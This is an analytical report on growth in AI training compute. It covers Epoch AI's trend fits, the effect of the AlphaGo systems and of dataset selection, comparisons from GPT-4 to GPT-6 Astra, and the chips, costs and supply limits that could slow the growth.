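The cut-off of 0.76 provides no independent evidence for a second group, because the researchers picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chose a threshold that reproduced their choice. A single group with a normal distribution would have about 22% of its models more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. In one of the study's tables, 19 of the 79 models from 2016 to 2022 are large-scale, a similar share at 24%. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 changes the large-scale doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact cut-off, but this doesn't show whether there are two groups.

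Neither reading fully explains the table. For all models together, the doubling time is 3.7 months in the first part and 4.5 in the second, but 5.7 over the whole period, which is slower than in either part. This can happen only if the second line starts below the end of the first. The first line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second starts at 5 × 10^19, a drop by a factor of 20 that a simple slowdown would not produce. Regular-scale models also show a drop, by a factor of five, so separating out the large-scale models doesn't remove the pattern. The most likely explanation is noise, since 5.7 months lies within the intervals for both parts in both groups.

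The separate trends for regular-scale and large-scale models could not have continued for long. The fitted line for large-scale models was more than 1,000 times as high as the line for regular-scale models in 2016, but only 30 times as high by 2022. At those rates the lines would cross around 2027, and regular-scale models would then be larger than large-scale ones, which the definition rules out. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they were not confident in the distinction. Epoch AI's later refit, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, replaced it with a running list of the ten largest models.

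### How two AlphaGo systems changed the trend

Sevilla and colleagues also fitted lines to record-setting models alone, those that used more compute than every model before them. They caution against relying on these lines because a few outliers can dominate them. For example, the compute of record-setting models doubled every 7.5 months between 2016 and 2022 if one leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that DeepMind published in 2017. With both included, the doubling time is one year according to the paper's text but 8.5 months according to its table, which gives an interval from 2.3 to 19.3 months. The line also fits worse with the two systems included, accounting for 66% of the variation in the logarithm of compute instead of 93%.

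Two systems can have such an effect because an early record keeps later models that used less compute off the list of records. In the 2022 dataset, AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any system before it, and AlphaGo Zero then doubled that. No model in the dataset exceeded AlphaGo Zero until August 2021, so none published in between is on the list. The list has seven models when the two AlphaGo systems are included and nine when they are excluded.

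The effect also depends on where the systems fall in the series. OpenAI's data ended in 2017, so AlphaGo Zero raised the end of the trend line and made growth look faster. Lyzhov's comparison began with AlphaGo Zero, which made later growth look slower. Epoch AI excluded both systems from its later refit, partly because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data.

Epoch AI has since revised the estimates. Its current database lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20. OpenAI's ratio implies at least 1.4 × 10^23 for AlphaGo Zero, more than 200 times the new figure. The revised estimates may leave out the simulated games.

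On the new figures, neither system set a record. The largest run up to the end of 2017 becomes that of Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. This changes the history considerably:

| | Growth in compute | Time between them | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to GNMT | about 14,000× | 48 months | 3.5 months |
| GNMT to GPT-3 | about 47× | 44 months | 7.9 months |

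Each row compares only two systems, so the doubling times are rough. They still support parts of both earlier accounts. Up to 2016, compute grew about as fast as OpenAI had found, even with AlphaGo Zero excluded. Growth then slowed to less than half that pace, as Lyzhov's note would suggest, but it did not stop.

DeepMind's two projects changed the measured trend in record-setting models for about four years, but there is no sign that they changed the pace for everyone else. Training compute doubled every 5.3 months among all models from 2010 to 2016, and every 5.9 months among regular-scale models from 2016 to 2022. A single developer can therefore greatly change the measured trend in record-setting models while having little effect on the growth of the field.

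### Which models enter the data

None of these studies used a random sample of training runs. Sevilla and colleagues drew mostly on academic publications in English and could include a system only if its paper gave enough detail to estimate the compute. They think the language restriction matters little, because most important work appears in English. Relying on publications is a more serious limitation, because it leaves out many commercial systems.

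Their notability rules favour models that are large and recent. They think this makes the estimated doubling time too long, because the training compute of the largest models had been growing more slowly than that of the others. This was true after 2017, but before then training compute doubled every 3.0 months for large-scale models and every 4.5 months for regular-scale ones, so a preference for large models would have made growth look faster. OpenAI selected for high compute and its data ended in 2017, so its estimate of growth would have been too high.

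A bigger dataset would contain more obscure papers, which tend to describe experiments that used less compute. Adding such papers evenly across the years would lower the trend line without changing its slope. In practice, obscure papers from recent decades are easier to find than older ones. Sevilla and colleagues expected that adding them would lower the later part of the pre-2010 trend line and so slightly lengthen its doubling time. For recent years, they expected the doubling time to shorten, because large models, whose compute grows more slowly, would make up a smaller share of the data.

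The switch to personal judgement for papers from 2020 onwards may also introduce bias. It affects the last two years of the series, where each model strongly affects the slope. If the researchers noticed new models mainly because they were large, the line would be too steep.

Most of the largest models come from companies, which may not publish their results. If a record-setting model is missing from the end of the series, growth looks slower than it was. Sevilla and colleagues list undisclosed models among the possible reasons why large-scale compute seemed to grow more slowly, along with the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large computing clusters, and limits on what companies could spend on one run.

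## Trend lines from larger datasets, and where the trend stands in 2026

Sevilla and colleagues had compute estimates for 98 notable models released between 2010 and 2022. When Epoch AI refitted the trend in May 2024, it had estimates for 333, including GPT-4 and other large language models released in the meantime. It recommended summarising recent growth as four- to fivefold a year, a doubling every five to six months.

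### What the 2024 refit found

| Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7 | 5.0 months |
| Ten largest, after a break | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9 | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4 to 12.2 | 3.7 months |
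| Ten largest language models, after a break | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 | 5.2 months |

The intervals are 90% intervals from resampling, although Epoch AI's summary labels the last one as 80%.

The growth rate for notable models hardly changed from the 2022 study, in which compute for regular-scale models doubled every 5.7 months. For models released after February 2022, compute grew an estimated 4.4-fold a year, but the interval, from 1.5 to 11.8, was too wide to tell from those models alone whether the trend had held.

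The growth rate for the largest models depends heavily on the definition of "largest". Sevilla and colleagues selected large-scale models by how far their training compute exceeded the average at the time. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives growth of 3.7-fold a year since 2010, compared with 5.3-fold for models that were in the top ten when released. Over five years, total growth at the two rates differs by a factor of six. Epoch AI switched to the top ten because outliers and models with little compute affect it less. The exact number of models matters little, since any cutoff from the top five to the top twenty gives growth between 5.15- and 5.44-fold a year.

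Training compute grew fastest for language models, but much of this growth was probably catching up. The series begins in June 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that nearly all large language models now use. Language models were then far smaller than the largest models in other fields. They caught up around mid-2020, about when GPT-3 appeared, and their growth slowed to roughly fivefold a year. If the fit also allows a jump in compute at the point where growth slowed, the later rate is 6.7-fold a year, so Epoch AI did not rule out a rate of up to seven. Extrapolating the earlier growth of 9.5-fold a year from GPT-3 would have put the largest run of March 2023 at 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

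### Whether growth slowed around 2018

The 4.2-fold rate assumes that growth among the largest models changed pace around 2018. To test this, Epoch AI compared four curves. Three of them can be written with the symbols used earlier for level shifts and slope changes, where T is the date of the break and D is 0 before it and 1 after:

simple: log C = a + bt

kinked: log C = a + bt + c(t − T)D

discontinuous: log C = a + bt + [d + c(t − T)]D

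The kinked curve is two straight lines that meet at T. In the discontinuous curve, the lines need not meet, so compute can jump as well as change its growth rate. The fourth curve is hyperbolic, so its growth rate keeps rising.

Extra adjustable numbers nearly always improve the fit, even when they describe nothing real. Epoch AI therefore scored the curves with the Bayesian information criterion,

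BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable numbers, n is the number of models and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. A lower score is better, and statisticians usually treat a difference of more than ten as very strong evidence. The table shows each curve's score minus that of the simple exponential.

| Models | Kinked | Discontinuous | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
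| All notable models | +6.2 | +9.5 | +2.7 |
| Ten largest, with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | −37.9 | −44.2 | +36.7 |
| Ten largest, without them | −20.9 | −19.2 | +39.1 |
| Ten largest language models | −14.9 | −15.5 | +18.7 |

A simple exponential is enough for notable models as a whole. Among the ten largest models, there is strong evidence of a break in the trend, and every resampled dataset favoured including a break over a simple exponential. Andrew Lohn had found a similar slowdown in 2023 using a different list, of models within 10% of the previous record.

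Epoch AI nevertheless treats the date and size of the slowdown as uncertain. Without the two AlphaGo systems, the kinked curve puts the break in January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Allowing a jump moves the best date to August 2018 and widens the interval to almost six years. The growth rate after the break is 4.2-fold per year with the kinked curve and 4.8-fold with the discontinuous one. Including the AlphaGo systems lowers these rates to 3.3 and 4.4. A five-year forecast using the highest of the four rates is more than six times as large as one using the lowest.

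In a second test, Epoch AI split the data into ten parts, fitted each curve to nine of them and measured its error on the tenth. With the AlphaGo systems excluded, the average squared error was 0.53 for the straight line and 0.51 for the kinked one, and the discontinuous curve did slightly worse than the straight line. A break therefore describes the past better but barely helps to predict a model left out of the fit, which is another reason for caution.

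The cause is also uncertain. One explanation that Epoch AI considers plausible is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could increase training compute quickly by using more of it. Runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain.

### Growth within single companies

Epoch AI also fitted separate lines for three companies, using models that at some point ranked among the company's ten largest. Compute grew 5.3-fold a year at OpenAI (interval 2.5 to 10.2), 4.9-fold at Google DeepMind (3.8 to 6.1) and 7.1-fold at Meta (4.8 to 10.1). The Google DeepMind data include models from Google's other research groups.

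These intervals are too wide to show that any company grew faster than the others. Training compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone grew 10.9-fold a year, but there are only five of them and the interval runs from 4 to 63. Epoch AI found no decisive evidence that Google's growth suddenly accelerated, although Gemini Ultra, its language model from December 2023, made it look that way. Google's growth appeared either to speed up or to slow down depending on the type of curve fitted, and neither curve predicted models left out of the fit better than a straight line did.

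The similar rates are weak evidence about who sets the pace. The three companies had built two of the three largest models known in May 2024, so their trends and the frontier trend include some of the same models. The companies may also have copied one another or faced the same limits on money and chips.

Since then, spending has been easier to track than the size of training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums also cover experiments and serving customers, so they can grow quickly even if the largest training run does not.

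### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

To check its four- to fivefold range, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 to the release dates of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the two largest models for which it had estimates. GPT-3 was released in May 2020 and trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The last two growth rates below come from fits to models released before GPT-3, one to notable models and one to the ten largest.

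| | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Predicted at 4× a year | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| Predicted at 5× a year | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Predicted at 3.2× a year | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Predicted at 6.9× a year | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |

The predictions at four- and fivefold growth are close, but they are not real forecasts, because the data used to estimate those rates included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The last two rows are a fairer test. A trend fitted in 2020 would have given a range spanning a factor of nine for GPT-4 and a factor of fifteen for Gemini Ultra, and both models fall within their ranges. The trend was therefore a rough guide to the next three years, much less exact than it appears when the rates are chosen afterwards.

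The GPT-4 figure is itself an outside estimate. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit format. At 33% utilization over 95 days, the total is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This matches Epoch AI's figure, which may come from the same leak.

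### The current figure and what it rests on

The latest published rate, from Epoch AI's dashboard as updated on 5 November 2026, is that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The dashboard tracks the top five models instead of the top ten. In its key findings, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold growth a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. Later entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, up to 18 November, do not revise the rate.

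Despite the November date, the line probably rests mostly on models up to Grok 4, from July 2025, which Epoch AI's key findings still listed as the largest known run in September 2026. Fivefold growth a year from January 2020 to November 2026 would have come to about 60,000-fold, but the dashboard shows total growth of about 10,000-fold among the top five since 2020. Growth of that size takes 5.7 years at the same pace, a period that ends in September 2025 if counted from January 2020, or early in 2026 if counted from the middle of 2020.

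One reason for the delay is that developers stopped publishing the figures needed to estimate training compute. OpenAI disclosed the number of parameters and training tokens for GPT-3, but disclosed neither when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and most leading American developers now withhold the same details. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models from 2023, of which only 44 have a compute estimate.

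OpenAI's disclosures about its leading model of September 2026 are typical. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits advances in pretraining and reinforcement learning and reports dozens of test scores, but gives no compute, parameter count or number of chips. In the public summary of training data that European Union rules require, OpenAI gives amounts only in very broad bands, such as "more than 1 million hours" of video. Developers sometimes reveal an upper limit on training compute. Willison (2025) records that after the writer Ethan Mollick wrote about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic told Mollick that it was not a 10^26 FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger.

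When developers don't disclose training compute, researchers use test scores to help decide which models to consider. For its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as high as the weakest of the original GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2, which are all known to exceed that level. It also searched two Chinese leaderboards for models that outscored others known to be just below 10^25 FLOP. These searches could miss a very large model that performed badly. They also rely on scores rising with compute, and that relationship weakened in 2025.

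### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, OpenAI trained each whole-numbered GPT model with about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining to continue that pattern. But Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

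Epoch AI's explanation begins with new reinforcement-learning methods, which researchers developed around September 2024 to train models to reason at length before answering. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so tripling post-training compute cost far less than tripling pretraining compute. With the new methods, it also improved models at least as much. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the methods let developers cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that costs $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train with the new methods could match one that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train without them.

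OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and presumably got a better one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and compute to do so. New post-training methods require many experiments and carefully designed training tasks, and each experiment takes longer on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to customers, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

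Hardware would have made a 10^27 run difficult in any case. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI training, at the start of 2025. A run of that size would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. Josh You thought it "pretty irresponsible" to tie up half the company's chips for three months when it also needed them for customers and experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years also requires computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which the analyst considered unrealistic. Spread over three years, the same increase requires about fivefold growth a year. OpenAI's old pattern was therefore faster than the frontier trend, and some kind of pause was likely.

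OpenAI used more compute in total but put less of it into the final training run of its main product. Epoch AI estimated that the company's research spending on compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### The largest run and the best model

GPT-5 had little effect on the fitted trend. It set no record for training compute, so a list of record-setting models excludes it, and a top-five list excludes it if five earlier models were larger. Such lists can therefore show steady growth even while the leading developers train smaller models.

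Between 2023 and 2025, compute grew much faster for the largest training runs than for most state-of-the-art models. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which is growth of at most 1.6-fold a year. The largest runs did not produce clearly better models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming rival models. Transformer reports much the same of Grok 4, which xAI had trained on more data than any earlier model. During this period, the trend in the largest run depended on a few companies' willingness to train a very large model, even if a smaller one might do as well.

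Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary. Post-training had used so little compute at first that developers could multiply it without adding much to the total, but only until it became a substantial part of the compute budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and the available estimates for GPT-6 Astra suggest that it did. Very large runs were also producing leading models again. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's combined index of test scores in September 2026, with 166 points against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

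### What counts as one run when post-training grows

When post-training used 1% as much compute as pretraining, researchers could leave it out of their estimates. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were able to scale up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months. The formula of six operations per parameter per training token would then miss half of the total compute.

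It also becomes harder to date the compute, because a developer can train one base model and then release a series of better versions, each with more reinforcement learning. In its projections of model numbers, Epoch AI counts such a series once. For instance, it counts the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 together with DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. A dataset that lists every version will count the pretraining, which is most of the operations, more than once. But if the later versions add a lot of compute, listing only the base model will miss part of the growth.

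Reinforcement learning also makes compute estimates based on test scores more likely to be too high for new models. The error varies by test, because reasoning training helps far more with mathematics and coding than with recalling facts.

### A test with the largest known runs

Comparing GPT-4 with Grok 4, one of the largest runs that followed it, gives a simple check on the fivefold rate. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 came out 2.3 years later and used about 5 × 10^26, or 24 times as much. That is growth of 3.9-fold a year, just below Epoch AI's interval of four- to sixfold.

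This result depends heavily on the estimate for Grok 4. Transformer mentions suggestions, which it considers dubious, that xAI had reached 10^27 FLOP, and other estimates closer to 10^26. Growth would have been 5.3-fold a year with the higher figure and twofold with the lower one.

The best available figure for 2026 is for GPT-6 Astra. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, says training the model took almost 10^27 operations, more than 50 million times the compute of GPT-1. The article describes its figures as estimates because the companies don't disclose the details. Its figure for GPT-4 is the same as Epoch AI's, so the two may share a source.

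Reports about the hardware allow a separate calculation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that this was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which made the chips, and identified them as its Grace Blackwell generation. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) adds that training took 90 to 120 days at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Each of these GPUs peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit format. For 105 days at 40% utilization, the total is

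100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 105 × 86,400 × 0.4 ≈ 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

This agrees well with the press estimate, but that estimate may have been based on the same reports. The number of chips has the best support, since it comes from the two companies involved. The duration is less certain, and OpenAI has not published the utilization or the number format. The chips' peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit format.

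The table below compares GPT-4 with three later models. The ranges for GPT-6 Astra assume 90 to 120 days of training and 30–50% utilization. The range for GPT-4.5 comes from the earlier calculation based on its probable cluster.

| Later model | Released | Training compute | Growth per year since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, from hardware | February 2025 | 1.4 to 4.7 × 10^26 | 2.6× to 4.9× |
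| Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.9× |
| GPT-6 Astra, press estimate | September 2026 | almost 10^27 | 3.0× |
| GPT-6 Astra, from hardware, 16-bit | September 2026 | 0.6 to 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.6× to 3.3× |
| GPT-6 Astra, from hardware, 8-bit | September 2026 | 1.2 to 2.6 × 10^27 | 3.2× to 4.0× |

None of these rates reaches fivefold a year. The most likely rate for the whole period since GPT-4 is about threefold, a doubling every seven and a half months. Compute only doubled in the fourteen months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, but that period is too short to be strong evidence. If one of the two estimates is wrong by a factor of two, growth was either close to zero or about threefold a year. An error of the same size in GPT-4's compute would only move the threefold rate to between 2.5 and 3.7.

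Pretraining compute may have grown even more slowly, because nearly all of GPT-4's compute went into pretraining, while the total for GPT-6 Astra includes an unknown amount of reinforcement learning. You (2025) forecast that no developer would complete a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027, and GPT-6 Astra's total of almost 10^27 FLOP is consistent with that forecast.

Part of the gap between threefold and the dashboard's fivefold comes from the starting point. From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, growth was 3.6-fold a year. A fit that begins at the start of 2020 also includes the smaller language models that made up the top five before GPT-3. T5, released in late 2019, used only about a tenth of GPT-3's compute. Including such models makes the line steeper because the fit then covers the end of the period when language models were rapidly catching up.

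The rest could in principle come from a larger, undisclosed run. Informal guesses for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, based on the computing the company probably had in late 2025, range from 5 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, so its training run may have been somewhat larger than GPT-6 Astra's. But fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 would have required a run of almost 6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated the monthly capacity of the largest site in December 2025. Twenty such runs are about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so that site would have needed more than a year for a run of 6 × 10^27 FLOP. A developer could have used several sites or a newer, larger one, but a secret run of that size seems unlikely. The largest runs have probably grown more slowly since 2023 than the published fivefold rate.

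OpenAI's next large run could raise the average again. Huang expects it to use 400,000 GPUs, though Infobae notes that he gave no starting date. With the same chips, duration and utilization, the run would reach about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Growth since GPT-4 would then average fourfold a year if OpenAI released the model at the end of 2026, or 3.2-fold if it released the model in September 2027.

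## What the growth consists of, and what could end it

The chip-time method calculates a training run's compute by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the length of the run and the utilization. Compute's yearly growth factor is therefore the product of the growth factors of these four quantities. Splitting the trend this way shows how developers sustained it and which sources of growth could run out.

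### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to three of the factors for frontier models released since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.53-fold and the peak speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Multiplied together, they give

1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41 = 3.65.

Training compute itself grew 4.17-fold a year. The product of the three trends is lower because developers disclose different details about different models, so each trend is based on a different set of models. Among models for which Epoch AI knew all three factors, the product grew 4.27-fold a year. Utilization, which Epoch AI left out, seems to have risen about 1.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth from the three factors, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

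*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of hardware, found similar results. The performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. The annual growth factor for training compute was therefore about 1.65 times the factor for supercomputer performance. Longer training runs (1.53-fold a year) and higher utilization (1.1-fold) together account for a factor of 1.68. The close match gives some support to these estimates, although the study's dataset covers only 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity.

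The makeup of the growth has changed since GPT-4. The table compares Epoch AI's factors with those for GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, which are calculated from each model's reported hardware. All figures are growth per year.

| | Frontier models since 2018 | GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.49× |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.03× |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.81× |
| Utilization | about 1.1× | 1.06× (assumed) |
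| Product | 4.0× | 2.9× |

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on four times as many chips as GPT-4, and each chip was eight times as fast. But the training run lasted about 105 days, compared with about 95 for GPT-4. If runs had kept lengthening 1.53-fold a year, compute would have grown about 4.4-fold a year between the two models. Growth may therefore have slowed to roughly threefold a year since 2023 because developers stopped making their largest runs longer. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from only two models, and their training durations are unconfirmed.

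### What the growth costs

Developers keep their chips after a run, so the cost of the run is mainly the value that the chips lose while it lasts. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated this loss as

cost of chips ≈ value per chip at the start × number of chips × years of training × 0.32.

The factor of 0.32 reflects how fast newer chips make old ones less valuable. The researchers then added the costs of servers, networking and electricity. For 41 frontier models, the cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud rental prices showed almost the same growth, 2.5-fold a year, but costs about twice as high. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, whose production costs the researchers had to estimate, raised the growth to about threefold a year.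 A shorter note, *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024), gives a rate equal to 2.8-fold a year.

If training compute grew 4.2-fold a year and its cost grew 2.4-fold, each dollar bought about 1.7 times as much compute as the year before. The depreciation formula assumes that chips improved more slowly, with performance per dollar rising 1.4-fold a year at a fixed precision. Lower-precision number formats and higher utilization probably explain much of the difference.

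A training run costs much less than the investment needed to carry it out. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final run cost $40 million and that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. Neither figure includes research staff. In the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, staff pay, including equity, made up 29–49% of total development costs.

Extending the trend from GPT-4, they expected the most expensive publicly announced run to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. GPT-6 Astra allows a rough test. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's B200, a chip of the same generation as those OpenAI used, at $37,000. For 100,000 chips and 105 days, the formula gives

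$37,000 × 100,000 × (105/365) × 0.32 ≈ $340 million.

Chips made up 44% of hardware and energy costs on average in the 2024 study, so the whole run would have cost close to $800 million. The trend implies $860 million for September 2026. Spending on the largest run has therefore stayed close to its earlier trend, even though compute has grown more slowly than before.

The newest figure for cost growth is for supercomputers rather than individual training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the hardware cost of leading systems rose 1.9-fold a year and their power demand doubled every year.

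### The largest run and the world's supply

World computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI fitted this rate to quarterly chip sales, measured in computing power. Sales and the total stock grow at the same rate only if growth is steady, but sales growth slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Epoch AI reported in October 2026. Growth in the stock slows later. The stock tripled in 2025, and if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, it will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027.

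If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the world's stock of computing power grows 3.3-fold, the run's share of that stock rises about 1.5-fold a year. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the run doubles relative to sales every year.

A run can take a larger share by using more of the world's chips at once or by using them for longer. Longer runs alone could account for most of the gap. With runs lengthening 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year, fivefold growth in compute needs only 3.3- to 3.6-fold growth in the computing power used at any one time, which is about as fast as the stock grows. Once runs stop lengthening, a developer that wants fivefold growth has to use a larger share of the world's chips each year.

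So far there is no sign that developers have done so. The 25,000 A100 chips reportedly used for GPT-4 had the computing power of about 7,900 H100s, or 3% of what Epoch AI records as sold in 2022. GPT-4's share of the whole stock was smaller, because these records omit chips from earlier years and from several manufacturers. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips equal about 250,000 H100s, just over 1% of what companies had bought by the end of 2025. If the stock triples every year and each run uses the same share of it for the same number of days, the compute per run also triples every year, which is close to the growth from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

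The share of computing power going to one training run could rise a long way before reaching a ceiling. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI guessed that the largest company might hold 33% of the power capacity for AI data centres and devote 80% of that to one run, or 26% of the total. Starting from 1%, the share would take about eight years to get there if it grew 1.5-fold a year, and almost five if it doubled each year. The chips exist, but a developer would have to outbid everyone else for them and take them from its own experiments and customers.

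The same arithmetic applies to whole companies, which are closer to the limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world's triples, they will reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their computing can grow no faster than the world's.

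### When longer runs stop paying

Developers have an economic reason to keep runs short. A run that starts later can use better chips and training methods, so it can produce a better model than a much longer run that finishes at the same time. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues used this argument in *The longest training run* (2022) to estimate that runs would stay below 14 to 15 months.

The simplest version takes a few lines. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date D, and the run lasts T years. Chips and methods improve at a continuous rate g, and the developer is committed to whatever is available at the start of the run. The value of the run is then proportional to

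T × e^(g(D − T)).

Lengthening the run raises the first factor at a proportional rate of 1/T, but it also means starting earlier, which lowers the second at a proportional rate of g. These effects balance when T = 1/g, and any run longer than that is worse.

Epoch AI later updated the inputs. It assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, and that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. Then

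g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and T = 1/1.40 = 0.71 years,

or 8.6 months. The interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because algorithmic progress could be anywhere between twofold and sixfold a year. Among 38 language models that ranked in the top five by compute at release, training time had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that pace, runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If compute was growing fivefold a year until then, it would grow 3.6-fold afterwards, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

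The calculation works better as an upper limit on training time than as a prediction of it. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* compared the 2022 model with past training runs. The lengths of those runs were consistent with all but the shortest of the model's upper bounds, but did not support its account of how researchers choose a length. In a comment on the critique, an Epoch AI researcher defended the argument as an upper bound and agreed that developers also weigh other factors.

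GPT-6 Astra's training time supports the critics on this point. If runs had lengthened 1.4-fold a year since GPT-4's 95 days, this one would have taken about 310 days. It took 90 to 120, well short of the calculated limit. Faster algorithmic progress would explain part of the difference, since the formula gives a limit of 5.7 months if methods improve sixfold a year. Competition may explain more, because a developer that trains for nine months has no new model to sell in the meantime. Longer runs seem to have stopped contributing to growth at OpenAI before 2027.

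### Lead times and cautious investors

The time it takes to build could also slow the growth. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that investors will not pay for a thousandfold increase in computing all at once, because they can't know whether it will earn back its cost. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting products to reach the market, and then decide whether to pay for the next increase. Each step takes longer than the last, because larger projects run into slower parts of the supply chain.

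| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

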